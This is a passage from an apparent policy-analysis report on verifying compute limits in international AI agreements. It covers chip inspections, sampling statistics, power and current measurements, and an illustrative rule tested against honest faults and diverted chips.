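| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model, 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Projected model, 10 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | – | – | 58 |

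Shavit's formula assumes that chips train at their full theoretical speed, which is cautious because slower training needs more chips and is easier to catch. The guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit, since a fingerprint from the first H operations could belong to a legal run. Using fewer chips for longer helps a violator by less than 5%, according to Shavit, because inspectors then have more chances to find each chip.

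More importantly, the formula assumes that the verifier knows every chip the operator owns and can inspect any of them. Shavit proposes an investigation if many of one owner's chips are lost or destroyed beyond recognition, and expects this to be rare. But an operator that can write off a few dozen chips a month as destroyed can remove the chips that hold the evidence, so the verifier also has to check the write-offs.

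Shavit estimated that catching runs of 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Under the same assumptions, the roughly 20 million frontier chips that Epoch AI now counts would require about twice as many inspectors.

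Later proposals mostly drop the fingerprints and check only whether chips are where they should be, which requires no new firmware. In Baker's "diversion detection inspections", inspectors name a random sample of chips that should be at a data centre or warehouse, and the operator has to produce them. Baker also suggests a minimum time between receiving a chip and shipping it out, so that the operator can't explain every missing chip by saying it was just shipped. Baker calculates that detecting a violation with 90% probability would take 580,000 examinations a year if the violation needs 10,000 chips out of 2.5 billion, and 58,000 if it needs 100,000.

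*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds a chain of custody, which makes the latest recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip. It argues that random audits would probably be enough, because a frontier training run needs many chips. This reasoning is sound for thousands of diverted chips but much weaker for ten. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* extends inspections to chip factories, where inventory audits could reveal chips that were never listed on any roster.

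### Missiles in empty shelters

A similar sampling problem arose when the United States considered hiding its MX nuclear missiles among thousands of shelters, most of them empty. Under an arms treaty, inspectors would have needed to confirm that the supposedly empty shelters held no extra missiles, preferably without learning where the permitted ones were. Berinati and Henry (1980), in *A Comparison of the Characteristics of Three Sampling Schemes*, analysed this problem for the US Department of Defense with a model of 4,000 shelters and 200 permitted missiles.

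In the simplest scheme, a numbered ball represents each shelter. The country that owns the missiles removes the 200 balls for its occupied shelters, and inspectors draw at random from the other 3,800. The chance of finding an illegal missile follows the same formula as for absent chips. Berinati and Henry define the "cheating fraction" as the total number of missiles divided by the permitted number, so 20 illegal missiles give 1.1 and 200 give 2.0. Their formula gives these chances of detection:

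| Illegal missiles | Cheating fraction | 20 shelters inspected | 100 shelters inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 | 10% | 41% |
| 120 | 1.6 | 48% | 96% |
| 200 | 2.0 | 66% | 99.6% |

Berinati and Henry considered 100 inspections probably tolerable, but warned that the chance of detecting a small violation might still be too low. A 95% chance of finding at least one of 20 illegal missiles would require 528 inspections.

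In another scheme, a neutral party draws the shelters in random sets of 20, and the owner states how many missiles are in each set. Inspectors would normally choose a set said to contain none. With 120 illegal missiles and one set inspected, they would detect the violation 48% of the time, but the owner could reduce this to about 30% by spreading its false statements over sets said to contain zero or one. This requires an unlikely mix of stated counts, so Berinati and Henry thought it feasible only for small violations. An operator with diverted chips could similarly list them under whichever explanation inspectors test least, such as "returned to manufacturer". The verifier should therefore sample every category and question an unusual mix.

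### Measuring a chip that will not answer

Inspections work best for detecting chips that have been removed from their servers. If a chip reported as broken is still in its server and secretly working, the inspector will find it where the operator said it was. In that case, the verifier needs a measurement that does not rely on the chip's own responses.

Measuring power is an obvious way to check the missing chips, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a power meter could miss. They found that the energy per operation on an NVIDIA A100 varied about 25-fold, mainly with the number format but also with the data. An operator can therefore run its declared work in an energy-saving way and use the saved energy for hidden work, while the total power still matches what the declared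 work could plausibly draw.

Even if the verifier confirms the number format of the declared work, the meter alone cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in that format. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster format. Real schedules may never reach this worst case, but the researchers built some that hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity. With all the extra restrictions they considered, the bound fell to 0.059. Those restrictions include re-running the declared work at a known clock speed, and no verifier can yet observe the clock reliably.

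A chip declared dead is an easier case because it has no declared work that could mask hidden work. The A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts when idle. With zero declared work, the formula of Kimpson and colleagues limits hidden work to at most 26% of capacity, or about 5% if the hidden operations used as much energy as the realistic model layers they tested. If the rule requires dead chips to be unplugged, even idle power would be suspicious.

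However, servers usually contain eight GPUs. If seven are working and the operator declares the eighth dead, a power meter on the whole server has to distinguish the eighth chip's power draw from the uncertainty in the other seven's. Kimpson and colleagues offer no bound for several chips that share a power supply. The verifier would need a meter for each chip, or a rule requiring the operator to remove dead chips from working servers.

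A power meter for the whole site could detect training from the pattern of power use instead of the total. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, simulated data-centre loads and tracked the rhythm that training produces as chips repeat the same steps together. The simulation has one dominant job over a background of smaller training jobs. A hidden job on 1% of the chips would resemble that background, so this method seems better suited to finding a large secret run than misuse of an allowance for missing chips.

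Clamping a sensor around a chip's power cable gives a much more detailed signal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from one NVIDIA H200 during training, inference (running a finished model) and idle periods, then built a detection program using only recordings of permitted work, meaning inference and idling. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

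The main weakness is the reference recording of permitted work. If the verifier forgets to include idling, the alarm sounds almost constantly when the chip is idle, so the mistake is obvious. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the program may learn to accept training and then miss it without warning. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one hidden run to zero. Kimpson also tested only one GPU and one small model, and did not adapt the disguises to the detector.

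This weakness matters much less for a chip declared dead, because the verifier expects to see no current and the operator has no reference recording to corrupt. The verifier would still have to clamp a sensor onto every power source. Kimpson's sensor missed the current that the GPU drew through its slot on the circuit board. Fitting sensors to 100,000 chips would be a large job. Fitting them only to absent chips would take less work, but technicians would have to attach about 250 sensors a day, and a violator could use each chip until its sensor was attached.

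The verifier could also record network traffic. Recorders on the switches inside the cluster would be more useful than recorders at its boundary, because a dead server should not exchange data with its neighbours. At the boundary, any message from a chip declared dead would contradict the declaration, but the operator could route the chip's data through a healthy server. The heavy traffic between chips during training never crosses the boundary. The finished model may, but a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is only 2 terabytes and would pass through a 100-gigabit-per-second link in under three minutes. If the traffic is encrypted, the recording shows its size and timing but not its content. Someone could also carry the model out on a disk.

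None of these measurements can detect a chip that has been removed from the building, because an empty slot draws no power and sends no traffic, just like a slot with a dead chip in it. Measuring how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server can help locate a working chip, but whoever diverted a chip can keep it from answering. Only a physical check can then show whether the missing chip is broken or gone. That check is more reliable if the operator has to move chips that have long been missing from the attestation out of their servers and into sealed storage, where they cannot do work.

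## How would a combined rule behave in practice?

An agreement could combine the measures described so far into one rule. The version below is only an illustration with round numbers, and no government or standards body has published it. On the roster of 100,000 chips, it works as follows:

- At least 98% of the roster must report each day, so at most 2,000 chips may be absent.
- At most 0.1% of the roster, or 100 chips, may be absent without an explanation.
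- No chip may be absent for more than 14 days unless an inspector has physically checked it.
- Each week, inspectors check 30 absent chips that they have chosen at random.
- The operator may repeat a failed round within 24 hours. A chip then counts as absent only if it misses both rounds.

The table shows the daily count in five cases. In an ordinary week, 1,000 chips are broken on average, repairs take four days, and about 250 chips go absent each day.

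| Case | Chips absent | Share reporting | 98% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 1,000 | 99.0% | Passes |
| Power fault removes 5,000 chips for six hours | 5,950 | 94.1% | Fails |
| Driver fault triples absences for a month | 3,000 | 97.0% | Fails |
| 300 chips diverted and reported as broken | 1,300 | 98.7% | Passes |
| 20 chips diverted and reported as broken | 1,020 | 99.0% | Passes |

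In the last four cases, the threshold alone fails two honest operators and passes two dishonest ones, so the other parts of the rule have to correct these errors.

### An ordinary week

An allowance of 2,000 is above the statistical limit derived earlier, even if racks fail as a unit. In that case, an honest operator would exceed it about once in five years.

The limit on unexplained absences is tighter. If failures take four hours to document, an average of 42 chips are unexplained, as calculated earlier. If all eight chips in a server fail together, the number would exceed 100 by chance about once a year. The repeat round would then pass, because the operator would have documented the failures by then.

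A less reliable cluster would need to record failures sooner. Salpekar and colleagues reported one failure every 18 minutes. At that rate, 640 chips a day would go absent if each failure took a whole server offline, and a four-hour delay in recording them would leave about 107 unexplained on average. A half-hour delay would reduce the average to 13, and it seems achievable, since the same researchers describe a diagnostic tool that collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. In about 1,500 failures they caused on purpose, the tool identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time.

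Most of the inspectors' work comes from the 14-day limit. With the spread of repair times assumed earlier, about 53 chips a week pass that limit, and the random sample brings the total to 83 checks a week. If each inspector does 1,000 checks a year, as Shavit assumed, this takes four or five inspectors.

The real workload could be several times larger. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a platform with about 2,000 accelerators where repair times depended mainly on an outside company's servicing schedule. If 2% of the chips failed each month and half of them were away for more than 14 days, about 230 a week would need a check, and inspectors would have to visit the vendor to see them.

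Honest errors in the operator's records add a little more work. At the 1% error rate used earlier, they will cause at least one mismatch in about 13 weeks of the year.

### A power fault

A six-hour fault has a one-in-four chance of coinciding with a brief daily round. If it does, the round fails both the 98% threshold and the limit on unexplained absences, and the operator repeats it once the power is back. The repeat passes if about four fifths of the 5,000 chips have restarted and the operator has documented the rest. The extra round costs very little compared with the outage. Fortune (2026) quotes estimates of lost revenue ranging from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute.

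Whether 24 hours is enough depends on how long recovery takes after the power returns. At the University of California, Davis, a breaker tripped in August and took down GPU servers. According to HPC at UCD's *Hive* (2026), power was back within two hours of the first notice, but the servers were to stay down until the next day. Backup power can prevent such an outage. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) describes a site in Virginia that lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel generators.

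Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) found in *Annual outage analysis 2026* that 55% of publicly reported outages ended within 12 hours, but the share lasting more than 48 hours had risen for the second year in a row. These figures include cyberattacks and cut cables, so they are only a rough guide to power faults. They also note that some large AI training sites were built quickly with relatively low resilience, and that these sites' failures are not yet well understood.

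A repeat round does not help when an outage lasts several days. Tom's Hardware reported that winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling at the Abilene site this year and forced several buildings offline for multiple days. An honest operator in that position would fail the rule as written, although an inspector could confirm in one visit that a building was offline.

A violator could also fake a power fault. If 5,000 H100s did hidden work for the full 24 hours before the repeat, they would complete 13.7 chip-years of work. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes 790 chip-years, so it would require 58 fake faults. The agreement should therefore limit the number of repeats per year.

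### A driver fault that lasts a month

The rule works badly in this case. With 3,000 chips absent, the operator fails on the first day, fails the repeat, and keeps failing all month. Explaining the absences doesn't help, because they still count against the 98% threshold. A tripled failure rate is only slightly worse than what has happened in practice. In the data of Kokolis and colleagues, the worst 30-day failure rate on the larger cluster was 2.7 times its long-run average.

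The fault also causes problems under other parts of the rule. If it keeps the same 2,000 extra chips offline all month, they all reach the 14-day limit together, and one inspector would need two years to check them. The operator might avoid these checks by restarting each chip with an older driver for long enough to sign a report. If different chips fail in turn, about 750 go absent each day, and a four-hour delay in documenting them leaves 125 unexplained at any time, which is over the limit for unexplained absences.

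The random checks give the verifier grounds for an exception. If all 30 chips in the first week's sample are where the operator said and the driver really has disabled them, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than about 290 of the 3,000 are diverted. After four weeks and 120 clean checks, that number falls to about 75. But the rule doesn't provide for using this evidence, so the two sides would have to negotiate an exception while the operator was failing every day.

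### 300 diverted chips

The operator in this case has filed 300 false explanations, and the round passes. On average, about 7 of the 30 chips that inspectors check at random each week are diverted, and the sample includes none of the 300 only about once in 2,900 weeks (2,600 if inspectors could draw the same chip twice). The random checks would therefore almost certainly catch the operator within a week, whereas the cumulative-sum test takes 26 days on average. In a week, the 300 chips do less than 6 chip-years of work, under 1% of what 10²⁵ operations require. Catching the operator this way requires no extra checks, because inspectors make these 30 anyway.

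### 20 diverted chips

Diverting 20 chips is much harder to detect. A week's sample misses all of them 55% of the time. If the chips stay diverted, the chance that every sample has missed them falls to 30% after two weeks, 16% after three, 9% after four and 5% after five.

The 14-day limit should end the search sooner, because an inspector must individually see each of the 20 chips once that chip has been absent that long. An operator could avoid this by returning chips in time and diverting others, which would leave the random checks as the main defence. Even so, 20 H100s working for five weeks do less than 2 chip-years of work, and they would need almost 40 years to reach 10²⁵ operations.

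This operator would not even have to lie. With about 42 chips normally unexplained, another 20 would usually fit under the limit of 100.

A fixed number of checks also becomes less effective when more chips are broken. If a driver fault had already raised real absences to 3,000, the same 30 checks would find at least one of the 20 diverted chips in only 18% of weeks. Checking 3% of the absent chips each week would be better than checking a fixed 30.

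A single diversion of 20 chips does little harm, but many such diversions could go undetected and add up, and the chips are hard to find afterwards. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, data centres with 10,000 chips are relatively easy to find, those with 1,000 may or may not be, and those with fewer than 100 would probably be difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious, writing that even a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 or 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out with full confidence if its owner actively conceals it.

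### Which settings matter most

The next table changes one setting at a time. The last column combines the random checks with those for the time limit.

| Change to the rule | Honest operator, ordinary day | Chance of finding any of 300 diverted chips in one week | Time for a 95% chance of finding any of 20 by random checks | Checks per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passes | 99.97% | 5 weeks | 83 |
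| 99.5% must report, not 98% | Fails | 99.97% | 5 weeks | 83 |
| 10 random checks, not 30 | Passes | 93% | 15 weeks | 63 |
| Physical check after 30 days, not 14 | Passes | 99.97% | 5 weeks | 31 |
| 50 unexplained absences, not 100 | Fails the first round about one day in four | 99.97% | 5 weeks | 83 |

The reporting threshold matters most to an honest operator. At 99.5%, only 500 chips may be absent, so an operator with 1,000 broken chips fails every day. If all the chips in a server fail together, the operator would have to cut its absence rate to about 0.34% to pass reliably. The stricter threshold doesn't improve the random checks.

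Loosening the threshold to 96% would let the operator with the driver fault pass if it documented absences quickly enough. But it would also increase the unused part of the allowance in an ordinary week from 1,000 chips to 3,000. Working inspections would find a diversion of that size in the first week, but if they failed, 3,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ operations in a little over three months.

The number of random checks matters most for small diversions. Cutting it from 30 to 10 saves about one inspector and triples the time needed to find 20 diverted chips. The cut makes little difference for 300 chips, which two weeks of checks would still find more than 99% of the time.

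The 14-day limit requires a lot of inspection for what it adds. Extending it to 30 days would save about 52 checks a week. If the inspectors spent that time on random checks instead, they would make about 82 random checks a week and have a 97% chance of finding one of the 20 diverted chips within two weeks. That is nearly as good as the 14-day limit, and random checks also work against an operator who rotates chips.

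### What the results depend on

Inspectors have to choose the sample themselves. If the operator can steer them towards the 1,000 chips that are really broken, they will never find a diverted one, however many they check. The operator should therefore have to commit to a list of absent chips and their locations before anyone draws the sample. If the two sides don't trust each other to make the draw, they could combine a secret random number from each side. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) develops a method of this kind for data. Its detection figures assume that an item the owner cannot reveal counts as a failure, and a chip the operator cannot produce should count as one too.

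The calculations also assume that a diverted chip can't send a valid report, and that an inspector can tell when a chip still in its rack is secretly working. The most important assumption is that the operator can't forge an explanation that would pass a physical check.

The Super Micro case shows how far people may go to do this. Prosecutors allege that the replicas described earlier numbered in the thousands, and that the defendants used some of them first for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025 and later for a US Commerce Department inspection (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). According to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection (Avellar and Grunewald). In October, one of the three defendants, a contractor, pleaded guilty to charges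 that included conspiracies to smuggle goods and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026).

If replicas deceived inspectors half the time, a week of checks would still have about a 39 in 40 chance of finding at least one of the 300 diverted chips. If 20 chips were diverted, reaching a 95% chance of detection would take about ten weeks instead of five. If replicas always deceived inspectors, the random checks and the 14-day limit would be useless, leaving only the 98% threshold. An operator with just 200 broken chips could then divert about 1,800 H100s and reach 10²⁵ operations in a little over five months.
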